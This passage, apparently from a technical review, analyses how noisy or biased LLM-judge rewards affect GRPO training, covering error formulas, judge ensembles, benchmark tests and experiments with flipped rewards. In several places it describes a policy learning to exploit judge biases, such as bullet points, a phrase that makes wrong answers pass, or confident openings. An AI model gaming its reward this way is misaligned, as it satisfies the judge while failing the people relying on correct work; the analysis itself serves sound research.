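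With division, they find that the factor becomes J × σ_true / σ_observed, where σ_true is the standard deviation of correctness and σ_observed that of the verdicts. For a judge that accepts 90% of correct responses and 30% of wrong ones, J is 0.6. The factor is then 0.61 if the policy is right half the time, but falls to 0.38 if it is right only 10% of the time. On a prompt that hard, only a quarter of the accepted responses are correct. The expected gradient still points in the right direction, because the judge is three times as likely to accept a correct response as a wrong one.

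Whether more calls would help depends on whether the judge's errors vary from call to call, which J does not measure. If this judge decides independently on each call, the average of many calls approaches 0.9 for each correct response and 0.3 for each wrong one. The gap is still 0.6, but dividing by the standard deviation restores the advantages that a perfect judge would give. If the judge instead always accepts the same 90% of correct responses and the same 30% of wrong ones, its J is also 0.6, but averaging more calls does not change the scores.

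#### What happens over a whole training run

Rad and colleagues use the J result to make a prediction about training. Their mean-field theory replaces random updates with their average and tracks p, the probability that the policy gives a wrong response to a particular prompt.

The average advantage of a correct response exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ(p), where σ(p) is the standard deviation of the verdicts. The policy learns from this gap only when it produces both kinds of response, which contributes a factor of p(1 − p). A change in the policy's parameters also moves p by an amount proportional to p(1 − p). In the simplest case, with one kind of correct response and one kind of wrong response, the result is

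dp/dt = −η × (J / σ(p)) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. Every factor except J is positive, so J alone decides the direction. When J is above zero, the share of wrong responses falls towards zero. When J is zero, there is no systematic change, only random drift. When J is below zero, the judge accepts wrong responses more often than correct ones, and the policy gets worse until it is always wrong. Rad and colleagues conclude that noise with a positive J changes the rate of learning but not its "fate". The equation also has a limit that no judge can remove: if the policy never produces a correct response, p stays at 1.

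They estimate that training with a judge whose J is 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect one. This is about right while the policy is correct half the time, but their equation implies a much longer delay later. With a perfect judge, σ(p) shrinks as wrong responses become rare, so dividing by it amplifies the effect of the few that remain. If the judge sometimes rejects correct responses, σ(p) stays well above zero and this amplification disappears. Late in training, the error rate p falls in proportion to 1/t² with a perfect judge but only 1/t with such a noisy one. Cutting the remaining errors to a tenth then requires total training to grow about threefold with the perfect judge and tenfold with the noisy one.

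A policy can also learn at different speeds from two judges with the same J. Suppose a strict judge rejects 70% of correct responses and all wrong ones, while a lenient judge accepts all correct responses and 70% of wrong ones. Both have a J of 0.3. For a policy that is right 10% of the time, the mean-field gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong responses is 1.76 with the strict judge and 0.68 with the lenient judge.

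The mean-field calculation exaggerates this difference because it leaves out the limited size of real groups. The strict judge rejects all eight responses in 78% of groups, and the policy learns nothing from those groups. An exact calculation for groups of eight gives a gap of 0.76 with the strict judge and 0.60 with the lenient one, against 2.33 with a perfect judge. The strict judge is still better for this weak policy, as Rad and colleagues found in training. The early difference is a likelier explanation for their finding than the late-stage rates they connect it to, because the late-stage rates favour the lenient judge. For a policy that is right 90% of the time, the two gaps are swapped and the lenient judge is better.

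### When a whole group's verdicts flip

So far the errors in a group have been independent. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, analyse the opposite case, in which every verdict in the group flips together with probability p. (Here p is the flip rate, not the share of wrong responses.)

A flip changes each reward from r_i to 1 − r_i and the group mean from m to 1 − m. The difference from the mean becomes

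(1 − r_i) − (1 − m) = −(r_i − m)

The standard deviation stays the same, so each advantage keeps its size and reverses its sign. The average advantage is therefore

(1 − p) × A_i + p × (−A_i) = (1 − 2p) × A_i

At a flip rate p of 20%, four out of five updates are correct and one is fully reversed, so on average 60% of the signal remains. This factor, 1 − 2p, equals J in this case, but it holds even with division by the standard deviation.

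Flipping verdicts independently does more damage than flipping a whole group's verdicts together at the same rate. Suppose one response in a group of eight is correct, and a perfect judge would give it an advantage of 2.65. If all eight verdicts flip together 20% of the time, the correct response's average advantage falls to 1.59. If each verdict flips independently 20% of the time, it falls to 1.26, and all eight verdicts are right only 17% of the time. Each response's expected reward is the same in both cases. The advantages differ because the trainer normalizes each group after the errors occur, and independent errors scramble the ranking within the group.

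Plesner and colleagues also examine a version with two independent errors per group. With probability a, the judge rejects every correct response in the group, and with probability b, it accepts every wrong one. If both errors happen, the advantages reverse. If only one happens, all rewards in the group are equal and the policy learns nothing from it. The average advantage is (1 − a − b) × A_i, which is again J times the true one. With a and b both at 20%, the group's advantages are correct 64% of the time, zero 32% of the time and reversed 4% of the time. The average is the same as with a single 20% flip, but the variance is half as large.

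An error added equally to every score in a group cancels when the trainer subtracts the group mean, even if the error changes on every call.

### Which biases cancel

The same subtraction removes some persistent errors:

| Judge bias | Example | Effect on GRPO's advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Every score is half a point too low | None |
| Bias tied to the prompt | Harsher scores on legal questions | None |
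| Narrow use of the scale | True gaps of 2 points become gaps of 1 | None by itself, but noise counts for more |
| Bias tied to a response's features | Half a point extra for bullet points | Remains, and the policy can learn it |
| Fixed error without a pattern | Misreads one particular response | Remains, but resembles noise |

El Mansouri and colleagues show that multiplying all rewards by a positive number and adding a constant leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged. This covers the first three rows. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a narrow scale still affects its advantages. Severity cancels only while the judge's scores can still reflect differences between responses, so it doesn't cancel when a judge is so lenient that it gives every response a 10.

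Bias tied to a feature affects the update only when the responses in a group differ in that feature. If four of eight responses use bullet points and the judge adds half a point for them, those four gain a quarter of a point relative to the group mean and the other four lose a quarter. Once the policy has learned to use bullet points in all eight responses, the bias cancels.

*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* describes a judge that scores a travel plan for several people and must weight each person's wishes. The weights vary between calls. Averaging across calls removes that variation, but the average still reflects the judge's typical weights, which may not be the ones the designer wanted. A plan that favours the people whom the judge overweights will still score too high.

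Even a small persistent bias eventually outweighs much larger noise. The sum of N independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 point is typically about √N points, while a constant bias of 0.05 points adds up to 0.05N. After 400 comparisons, the bias total is larger. This is a simplification, because the policy changes as it learns, but it explains why a long training run can average out noise and still follow a bias.

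### Fixed errors at temperature 0

At temperature 0, all of a judge's error may be bias. Such error can still act like noise in training, as with the judge that always misreads the same arbitrary tenth of responses.

*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* reports that Gemini 3 Flash, scoring travel plans from 1 to 10 at temperature 0, gave identical inputs identical scores. The researchers then rewrote each plan in 55 ways that kept its content, for instance by changing the order in which it discussed the travellers. The variance of the scores across these versions was between 0.12 and 1.72, depending on the number of travellers and the quality of the plan. In one case, reordering three travellers raised the score from 3.5 to 5.5.

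Suppose the policy orders the travellers haphazardly and no order tends to score better. Each new response then gets an error unrelated to anything the policy can repeat. Long responses are almost never identical, so the same error rarely recurs during training. Across the group, these fixed errors behave like independent noise, so the sign formula applies to them.

If plans that mention the most demanding traveller first usually score higher, the policy learns to exploit this bias by writing more of them. A fixed error has no average effect on the gradient if it is uncorrelated with the directions s_i in which the policy can change, but any correlation pushes the policy in a consistent direction.

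The policy can also learn an error that has no pattern if its responses repeat. In a task with short answers, the policy may produce the same wrong answer hundreds of times, and a judge that always accepts it will reinforce it each time. The same can happen late in training, when the policy's responses have become very similar. Sampling the judge at a higher temperature would help only if its average verdict on that answer were better than its most probable one.

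The reassuring result about J also fails here. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct responses, every wrong response that contains a certain phrase, and 10% of other wrong responses. If 2% of wrong responses contain the phrase, the overall false-positive rate is about 12% and J is still 0.78. Yet a wrong response with the phrase has a higher expected reward than a correct one. If the policy samples such responses often enough to reinforce them, they can replace the correct ones, and J will fall as they become more common.

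### Clipping, KL penalties and finite budgets

Real training also departs from these formulas in several other ways.

#### Clipping and optimizers

The clipping rule applies to the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities, with bounds of 0.8 and 1.28 in Plesner and colleagues' setup. Suppose earlier steps on the same batch have raised a token's ratio to 1.5. The clipped objective is then 1.28 if the advantage is +1 and −1.5 if it is −1. If a whole-group flip makes the two advantages equally likely, the objective averages −0.11 instead of zero, and the trainer can improve this average by moving the ratio back towards 1.28. Verdicts that carry no information about quality can therefore still pull the policy back towards its earlier state.

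The effect does not occur in the first update on a batch, when every ratio is 1. Rad and colleagues show that clipping also does not change their main equation when the update steps are small compared with the clipping bounds.

Adam, the optimizer Plesner and colleagues used, divides the gradient by a running estimate of its size, so a 40% smaller expected gradient doesn't necessarily make the policy's steps 40% smaller.

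Their reward also included a penalty of 0.25 for responses without a code block, which the flips did not affect. In groups where only some responses have this penalty, flipping the other rewards no longer reverses the advantages exactly. The policy can therefore learn to include a code block even at a flip rate of 50%. The same should happen when a trainer combines judge scores with a reliable format check, so an early rise in performance may reflect better formatting.

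#### KL penalties

A KL penalty pulls the policy towards a reference copy. Rad and colleagues find that training settles where this pull balances the reward. If J is positive, the policy ends up better than the reference copy but not perfect. If J is zero, it returns to the reference copy, and if J is negative, it ends up worse than the reference copy.

Noise weakens the reward relative to the penalty, so it lowers the policy's final accuracy as well as slowing its learning. El Mansouri and colleagues prove this for a version of GRPO that solves each penalized update exactly. In their formula, a policy that starts at 50% accuracy with a strong penalty (β = 2) settles at about 76% with a perfect judge, but at about 65% with a judge that accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones. With half that penalty, accuracy approaches 100% with the perfect judge but stops at about 78%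 with the noisy one.

Rad and colleagues' claim that noise doesn't change the outcome of training applies to training without a KL penalty, which explains its apparent conflict with the other paper. In both analyses, a noisy judge with a positive J can lead to near-perfect accuracy as the penalty shrinks towards zero.

#### Limited training and a changing J

Even without a penalty, the prediction of equal final accuracy applies only to unlimited training. If training stops after a fixed number of steps, slower learning results in lower accuracy. Rad and colleagues stopped after 1,410 steps and left open whether their noisy runs would have caught up.

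GRPO compares only responses to the same prompt, so the direction of learning is also set separately for each prompt. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 49% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% to the easiest. If it accepted 30% of wrong responses to both, J would be 0.69 on the easy problems and 0.21 on the hard ones. If it accepted more than 51%, J would be negative on the hard problems but still positive on the easy ones.

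J can also change during training, because the policy's mistakes change. The share of wrong responses that the same verifier rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them became stronger. If the true-positive rate stayed at 90%, J would fall from 0.58 to 0.07.

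## Benchmark tests of averaging over calls, prompts and judges

The simplest way to reduce judge noise is to score each response several times and average the scores. Averaging k independent calls reduces the noise variance to σ²_noise / k but does not change the bias.

Correlated errors average out more slowly. Suppose each of k scores has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two scores have a correlation of r. The variance of the mean error is then

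σ² × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

The mean of n independent scores would have an error variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If the correlation r is 0, k scores count as k independent scores, and if r is 1, they count as one. For values in between, the effective number of independent scores, n_eff, approaches 1/r as k grows, so at a correlation of 0.5 any number of scores is equivalent to at most two independent ones.

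The formula also covers repeated calls to one judge, if the error includes the judge's bias. In Sunkavalli's essay data, a judge's persistent reaction to a particular essay had a variance of 3,471, and the variation between repeat calls had a variance of 1,877. Two scores of an essay by the same judge share that reaction, so r is 3,471/(3,471 + 1,877), or 0.65. Nine calls to one judge are worth 1.45 single scores from independent judges, and unlimited calls are worth 1.54. The real figures are lower, because these variances leave out any error that all the judges share.

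### A panel of nine judges

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this correlation for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was natural language inference, in which the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their most common label counted as correct. Every judge labelled the same 1,000 items at temperature 0.

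The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.391, which gives

n_eff = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Five of these judges provide 1.96 effective votes, and an unlimited number of similar judges would provide only about 2.6. The raw counts also show that the judges' errors are dependent. All nine judges were right on 290 items, and all nine were wrong on 51. For independent judges with the same error rates, the expected counts would be about 29 and fewer than one.

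Kohli repeated the test on two similar datasets and on RewardBench, a benchmark where the judge picks the better of two responses:

| Dataset | Majority of nine judges | Best single judge | Prediction for nine independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Comparing the panel with the best judge is a little unfair to the panel, because finding the best judge requires labelled data. The average judge was right on 67.5% of the MNLI items, so the panel beat a randomly picked judge by 4.5 points on average. Voting rules that weighted the judges by accuracy or estimated each judge's typical mistakes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges.

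Ambiguous items could explain some of the shared errors. If people split 40 to 35 between two labels, nine sensible judges might all choose the less popular one. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes. The number of effective votes could differ within a GRPO group, because errors that affect all the responses to a prompt equally would cancel there.

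### Repeated calls to one judge

Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested plain averaging on RewardBench 2, where each example has one correct response and three worse ones. At temperature 1, the judge wrote a short explanation and then rated one response from 1 to 10. They counted an example as correct only if the correct response alone had the highest mean score, so a tie for highest was an error.

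| Judge | 1 call | 2 calls | 3 calls | 5 calls | 8 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.7% | 77.3% | 78.4% | 80.1% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.8% | 73.0% | 74.8% | 77.1% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.3% | 60.8% | 65.4% | 69.6% | 71.4% |

Averaging three calls gave nearly 70% of the gain from averaging eight. This is close to the expected share, since three calls remove two thirds of the noise variance and eight remove seven eighths. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved by a similar amount, from 72.3% with one call to 82.7% with eight.

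Much of the gain from averaging came from breaking ties, though many of them broke in favor of a wrong response. GPT-5.4's scores left no single winner in 20.4% of examples with one call and 4.5% with eight. By subtraction, a wrong response won outright in 7.9% of examples with one call and 14.0% with eight.

If every tie had been between the correct response and one other, and a coin flip had settled it, accuracy would have been 81.9% with one call and 83.8% with eight, a gain of 2 percentage points instead of 10. The gain under fair tie-breaking would probably have been between those two figures, because some ties must have involved more responses or left out the correct one. Repeat scores also varied little, with an average standard deviation of about 0.3 points, half of what Yagubyan measured on a scale of the same length. Averaging helped largely because it turned whole-number scores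 into finer ones.

Averaging eight calls raised accuracy even at temperature 0, from 72.5% to 77.1%. Lail and Markham attribute this to rounding differences on the provider's hardware. Sampling at temperatures above 0 made averaging more useful and had little effect on single-call accuracy, which was between 71% and 73% at every temperature they tried.

They also added one sentence to the judge prompt, worded differently for each category. For mathematics, it told the judge to check the reasoning and the final answer. This raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 71.7% to 74.7% with one call and from 81.5% to 83.6% with eight. The spread of repeat scores hardly changed, so the sentence must have improved the judge's average scores, which extra calls cannot do. On instructions with precise formatting constraints, GPT-5.4 was right only 44.7% of the time even with eight calls, up from 34.0% with one.

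#### Sampling new criteria with each call

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, trained a judge whose repeated calls would differ in useful ways. Their model, DeepSeek-GRM-27B, first writes the principles it will apply to the responses, then a critique, and then a score from 1 to 10 for each response. They drew up to 32 such samples at temperature 0.5, shuffled the responses before sampling, and added up the scores. The table gives average accuracy over four benchmark scores:

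| Judge | 1 sample | 8 samples | 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B | 67.9 | 70.6 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B with filter | – | 72.0 | 72.8 |
| Conventional judge | 67.0 | 67.6 | – |
| CLoud (critique, then a numerical output layer) | 68.5 | 68.8 | – |

CLoud gained little because its scores hardly varied, even though its critiques varied. DeepSeek-GRM gained more, but one call at temperature 0 already scored 69.9. Eight samples raised that by 0.7 points, and 32 raised it by 1.1.

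The filter is a second model, which Liu and colleagues trained on labelled examples to predict whether a sample's verdict is correct. In the tests above, they kept the half of the samples that it rated highest. Because the labels add new information, the filter can recognize and remove a mistake that most samples share, which adding up all the scores would preserve. The filter made the largest difference on a benchmark of tasks with checkable answers, where a single call at temperature 0 scored 59.8, 32 samples scored 60.4, and 32 samples with the filter scored 63.2.

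### Voting on a winner

Judges that pick the better of two responses return no score to average, so researchers usually take a majority vote. Suppose a judge picks the right response with probability q on each call. If q is 0.7, a majority of five calls is right 84% of the time and a majority of nine is right 90% of the time. If q is 0.4, the majority is right 32% of the time with five calls and 27% with nine. Voting makes the judge's more common verdict more likely to be the final one, even when that verdict is wrong. On a benchmark with equal numbers of both kinds of item, accuracy would rise only from 55% with one call to 58% with nine.

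Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Reward*, tested voting with a model they trained to compare answers to questions about images. On one benchmark, *VL-RewardBench* (2024), accuracy rose from 71.9% for one run at temperature 0 to 76.5% for a majority vote over 15 runs at temperature 1. On a second benchmark, it rose only from 82.2% to 83.3%. Accuracy there rose on coding comparisons from 79.6% to 85.8%, but fell on mathematics comparisons from 83.1% to 81.3%. Most of the improvement came within the first five runs.

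They also report that at least one of the 15 runs was right for almost every example, and infer that the model has the potential to classify them all correctly. This is weak evidence, because there are only two options and 15 random guesses would also include the right one almost every time.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *VideoRewardBench*, used 1,563 pairs of answers to questions about videos. They sampled at temperature 1 and reversed the order of the two answers in half the runs, so their gains include some averaging over position bias. Going from one run to nine raised accuracy by 10.6 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 5.5 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 14.3 for R1-Reward, a further-trained version of that Qwen model. R1-Reward had more room to improve, since its accuracy in a single run at temperature 0 was only 39.0%, against 54.6% for the Qwen model. With up to 21 runs, the two reached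 similar accuracy.

#### An earlier test that found no gain

*VL-RewardBench* had reported much less encouraging results for voting. GPT-4o improved from 60.3% to 62.7% with seven runs, GPT-4o mini did not improve, and two open-weight models, Qwen2-VL-72B and Molmo-72B, lost 1.7 and 2.6 points with five runs.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues blame the sampling settings, a temperature of 0.2 and a top-p of 0.2. Top-p restricts sampling to the most probable tokens that together reach a given share of the probability. At 0.2, if the most probable token has a probability of 20% or more, it is the only candidate. The runs would then be nearly identical. Voting among identical runs shouldn't change accuracy, so this explains the missing gains well but not the losses. *VLRMBench* (2025) supports the explanation. It used a temperature of 0.9, and voting improved the accuracy of a small Qwen model by 12.4%.

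A higher temperature isn't always better, however. In *VideoRewardBench*, voting with LLaVA-Critic-72B at temperature 1 did worse than a single run at temperature 0, no matter how many runs were included in the vote. At temperature 0.5, voting took nine runs to beat that single run. Measuring the gain from voting against one sampled run can therefore overstate what a trainer would gain by switching from temperature 0 to voting.

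### Means, votes and token probabilities

When a judge returns scores, voting for the most common one discards information that the mean preserves. In the earlier example, response A had the higher most probable score but B had the higher average, so a vote over many calls would put A first and the mean would put B first. *VideoRewardBench* reports that majority voting did not help MM-RLHF-Reward, a model that writes a critique and then outputs a number, but summing its scores over seven runs raised its accuracy from 54.5% to 56.5%.

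A trainer can sometimes get the mean from a single call. Before the software picks the score token, the judge assigns a probability to every possible score, and these probabilities give the expected score:

expected score = Σ s × P(s)

If a judge assigns 50% probability to a score of 7, 30% to 8 and 20% to 6, the expected score is 7.1. For a judge that writes only the score, this equals the average score over unlimited calls at temperature 1.

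Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared expected scores with most probable scores for four judges. Across all their settings, the expected value was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. The results for rating single responses on RewardBench, on a scale from 1 to 9, were:

| Judge | No critique, most probable score | No critique, expected score | Critique, most probable score | Critique, expected score |
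|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% | 85.1% | 87.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 69.6% | 72.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.7% | 72.1% | 60.4% | 63.8% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 66.0% | 75.2% | 64.3% | 64.6% |

Ties again account for most of the difference. Without a critique, the most probable scores tied in 17% of pairs with GPT-4o and 35% with Llama. On those pairs, the expected score picked the right response 72% and 69% of the time. On the remaining pairs, the two methods were about equally accurate. Wang and colleagues gave half credit for ties, so unlike the RewardBench 2 results, these gains don't depend on a harsh scoring rule. Using a finer scale instead didn't reduce ties for GPT-4o, whose most probable scores tied in 20% of pairs when it scored from 1 to 99.

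#### How a critique narrows the distribution

With every judge in the table, the expected score helped less when the judge wrote a critique first. Asking a judge to reason before it answers, known as chain-of-thought prompting, makes its score distribution more concentrated. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the distribution's standard deviation in this test fell from 0.103 without a critique to 0.039 with one for GPT-4o, and from 0.101 to 0.060 for Llama.

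The judge has not necessarily become more certain about the response. Suppose a judge notices a missing dosage on half of its calls. When it notices, it writes this down and gives a 5, and otherwise it gives an 8. Its long-run average is 6.5. But after either critique, nearly all the probability is on one number, so the expected score from a single call is about 5 or about 8. The law of total variance describes this split:

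total variance = average variance after a given critique + variance between critiques

Averaging over the score-token probabilities from one call removes the variation from sampling the score, but not the variation between critiques. Reducing the variation between critiques requires averaging over several calls with different critiques. Wang and colleagues generated one critique per judgment with greedy decoding, so they neither measured this variation nor tested averages over many critiques.

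Their finding that critiques often reduce accuracy also holds only for certain formats. When the judge gave scores and they used the expected value, omitting the critique was better in 30 of 40 cases. But smaller models often needed the critique to choose between two responses. On MT-Bench, Prometheus was right 75.4% of the time with a critique and 33.4% without one. Critiques also often helped in the rubric tests by Zhang, Li and colleagues. A trainer who drops the critique to get an expected score with less compute should therefore check accuracy on their own task.

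### Changing the wording or the judge

Papers on "ensembling" may mean any of three operations, which remove different errors:

| What changes between calls | What averaging reduces | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Judge noise | All judge bias |
| The wording of the prompt | Judge noise and effects of wording | The judge's bias under every wording |
| The judge | Judge noise and biases peculiar to one judge | Biases that the judges share |

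DeepSeek-GRM combines averaging over calls with averaging over prompts, because each sample generates new principles and Liu and colleagues also shuffled the responses. Its gains therefore don't isolate the effect of reducing judge noise.

In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of wording separately. They took prompts for several kinds of judgment, wrote four paraphrases of each, and ran all five versions with five models at a temperature near 0. In one pair, one prompt asked whether a response was "understandable" and the other asked whether it was "clear and easy to comprehend". They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which, like Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

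Verdicts from five runs with the same wording agreed with a kappa of 0.89, while verdicts from the five different wordings had an average kappa of about 0.40. Repeating the same wording at temperature 0.7 gave 0.39, so paraphrasing changed the verdicts about as much as sampling at that temperature did. Ten human annotators given the same sets of instructions reached 0.80. The models were most consistent when checking whether an answer was faithful to its evidence (0.69) and least consistent when judging the overall quality of a dialogue (0.26).

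No wording was reliably the best. Subasic and colleagues compared the five wordings by correlation with human scores on three datasets, and the original prompt came fourth, fourth and third. The differences were tiny, with correlations of 0.44, 0.49 and 0.49 for the best wording on each dataset and 0.42, 0.47 and 0.49 for the original. Because the wordings were about equally good but disagreed on individual items, averaging should help. If kappa is treated as an intraclass correlation, the formula for φ(k) gives a reliability of 0.77 for the mean of five wordings. Subasic and colleagues report much more stable verdicts after combining wordings, although stable verdicts can share a bias.

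If several wordings of the judge prompt are equally good and each response gets eight calls, it is better to use eight wordings once each than to repeat one. Both approaches cut the judge noise to an eighth, but using eight wordings also reduces the effects of wording. In GRPO, every response in a group should get the same eight wordings, so that a harsh wording lowers all the scores together.

A trainer can also vary the order of the two responses. Wang and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and compared two ways of combining the results. Suppose a judge prefers response A with probability 90% when A comes first and 40% when it comes second. Picking a winner for each order gives each response one win, so they tie. Averaging the probabilities first gives A 65%, so A wins. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote a critique, averaging first raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%.

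Changing the judge can remove biases that rewording the prompt leaves in place, but only if the judges make different mistakes. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), a benchmark on rating debate speeches, gained about 5 points by combining three weak judges, but combining the stronger judges had no effect. Kohli's correlations may explain why. The three most correlated pairs of judges all came from different developers, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of votes to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

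Kohli also found that the other two operations don't make a panel more independent. Rewording the prompt for all nine judges left the effective number at 2.17, as did raising the temperature to 0.5. Asking for a chain of thought lowered it to 1.94, and the panel's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 69.2%.

### From benchmark accuracy to training

All these tests scored fixed responses, and none trained a policy on the averaged scores. Wang and colleagues say they did not explore reinforcement learning, and Liu and colleagues leave it to future work. Higher benchmark accuracy doesn't guarantee a better policy, so experiments that use judge ensembles as a training reward need separate treatment.

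One reason is that benchmarks and training treat ties differently. Lail and Markham counted a tie and a wrong winner as equal errors, but in GRPO a tie gives the policy no signal, while a wrong order pushes it toward the worse response. In their test, the share of correct winners minus the share of wrong ones rose only 3.7 points, from 63.8 with one call to 67.5 with eight, while accuracy rose 9.8 points.

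Benchmark designers also choose examples in which one response is better. A training group may contain only equally good responses, in which case breaking the ties between them only adds noise.

The responses in a benchmark are fixed, but a policy in training shifts towards responses that score well. Averaging makes every consistent preference of the judge easier for the policy to learn, including biases it can exploit. Suppose a judge adds half a point for a confident opening, and the noise in each call has a standard deviation of 1 point. A response with a confident opening then outscores an equally good one without it 64% of the time with one call per response, and 84% of the time with the mean of eight calls.

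## Training with random errors injected into the reward

To measure how random errors affect a trained policy, researchers start with a coding or mathematics task that a program can check almost perfectly. During training, they corrupt the program's verdicts at a chosen rate. They then evaluate the policy with the uncorrupted checker and compare it with a policy trained on clean rewards.

### Flipped unit tests

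Plesner and colleagues trained policies on MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems), a set of short programming tasks with three unit tests each. The reward was the share of tests a program passed. Each time one of the 374 training problems came up, the policy wrote 16 programs, which produced 48 pass/fail verdicts, and the trainer made a new random choice of which verdicts to flip.

In the main experiment, all 48 verdicts flipped together or not at all. The policy was Qwen3 8B, and its average reward on 90 validation problems was 0.487 before training. The table gives the average of two evaluations late in training:

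| Flip rate | Runs | Average reward | Loss (points) | 95% interval for the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.890 | – | – |
| 5% | 3 | 0.882 | 0.8 | −2.7 to 4.3 |
| 10% | 6 | 0.884 | 0.6 | −1.8 to 3.0 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.884 | 0.6 | −1.8 to 2.9 |
| 30% | 4 | 0.870 | 2.0 | −0.2 to 4.2 |
| 40% | 4 | 0.806 | 8.4 | 3.8 to 13.1 |
| 50% | 4 | 0.355 | 53.5 | Too wide to be useful |

Up to a flip rate of 20%, the average loss stayed below one point, which is less than one of the 90 problems. But the intervals are consistent with a loss of about three points at 20%, and they account only for variation between training runs, not for the choice of problems. For comparison, lowering the policy's sampling temperature from 1 to 0.7 cut the best reward of a clean run from 0.900 to 0.803, slightly more than flipping 40% of groups did.

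At a flip rate of 40%, the policy became less reliable but could still solve as many problems. A single program passed all three tests 75.6% of the time at best, down from 81.4% with clean rewards. With 16 attempts per problem, at least one program passed on 89.4% of problems in both cases.

Some of this tolerance may come from formatting, since the flips left the penalty for a missing code block in place and many early responses ran out of tokens before they reached an answer. Another run used the two independent errors per group described earlier, each with a probability of 50%. Its verdicts didn't favour correct programs on average, but the best validation reward still reached 0.781. If formatting accounts for much of the rise from 0.487 to 0.890, noise in the test verdicts could have reduced less of that gain than the totals suggest.

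#### Flipping one program at a time

Plesner and colleagues also compared four patterns of error at the same flip rate of 10%. The table gives the best and the last validation reward:

| What flips together | Qwen3 8B, best | Qwen3 8B, last | GLM4 9B, best | GLM4 9B, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean rewards) | 0.900 | 0.884 | 0.905 | 0.884 |
| All tests for all 16 programs | 0.891 | 0.883 | 0.900 | 0.895 |
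| One test for all 16 programs | 0.893 | 0.881 | 0.891 | 0.869 |
| All tests for one program | 0.864 | 0.863 | 0.866 | 0.835 |
| One test for one program | 0.854 | 0.852 | 0.875 | 0.864 |

Errors applied to each program separately lowered the best reward by 3.0 to 4.6 points, while errors shared by the group lowered it by at most 1.4. Most of these settings had only one or two runs, so the exact sizes of the drops are uncertain, but separate errors lowered the reward more than shared errors did for both policies.

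Ties are a likely reason. Suppose all 16 programs pass all their tests, as must happen often once the policy is good. An error shared by all 16 leaves their rewards equal, so the policy correctly learns nothing. If each program's verdicts flip together with a probability of 10%, independently of the other programs, only 19% of such groups stay tied (0.9^16). If each of the 48 verdicts flips independently, fewer than 1% stay tied. In the remaining groups, the errors produce full-sized advantages, such as −3.87 for a correct program that is the only one of the 16 to fail.

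There is little evidence beyond this setting, and each condition was run only once. With whole-group flips, Llama 3.1 8B reached best rewards between 0.643 and 0.678, depending on the flip rate, compared with 0.658 with clean rewards. Another experiment used a different training algorithm and tested Qwen3 8B on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The model's accuracy rose from 54.0% to 60.0% with clean rewards and to 60.3% with 30% of groups flipped.

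### Flipped answers in mathematics

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped rewards at much higher rates with little apparent harm. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems, and when they flipped a question's rewards, they did so for all four responses. Before training, the model scored about 5% on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems. Its peak score was 75.85% with clean rewards and 72.02% with 40% of questions flipped. Training collapsed at 50%, where the reward carries no information.

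A flip rate of 40% leaves only a fifth of the average signal, so a loss of under four points looks surprisingly small. Lv and colleagues propose that responses with wrong answers still contain useful reasoning, and that rewarding them does little harm. To test this, they trained another policy without checking any answers. It received 0.025 points for each phrase from a list of 40 stock phrases, such as "First I need to". This policy peaked at 70.21% before its reasoning grew so long that it often hit the length limit.

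That result also makes the tolerance for errors less impressive. If a reward that ignores the answers can reach 70.21%, then checking them added only 5.6 points, and flipping the reward for 40% of questions removed 3.8 of those, or about two thirds. The comparison is rough because it uses peak scores and because the policy may learn something from the phrases themselves. Still, the large rise from 5% is weak evidence of how well a policy learns from noisy verdicts on correctness.

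The result also depends on the model. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study with the rewards flipped on 30% of questions, although J was still 0.4. Lv and colleagues report that this model did poorly even with clean rewards, and they limit their conclusion to models with strong reasoning ability.

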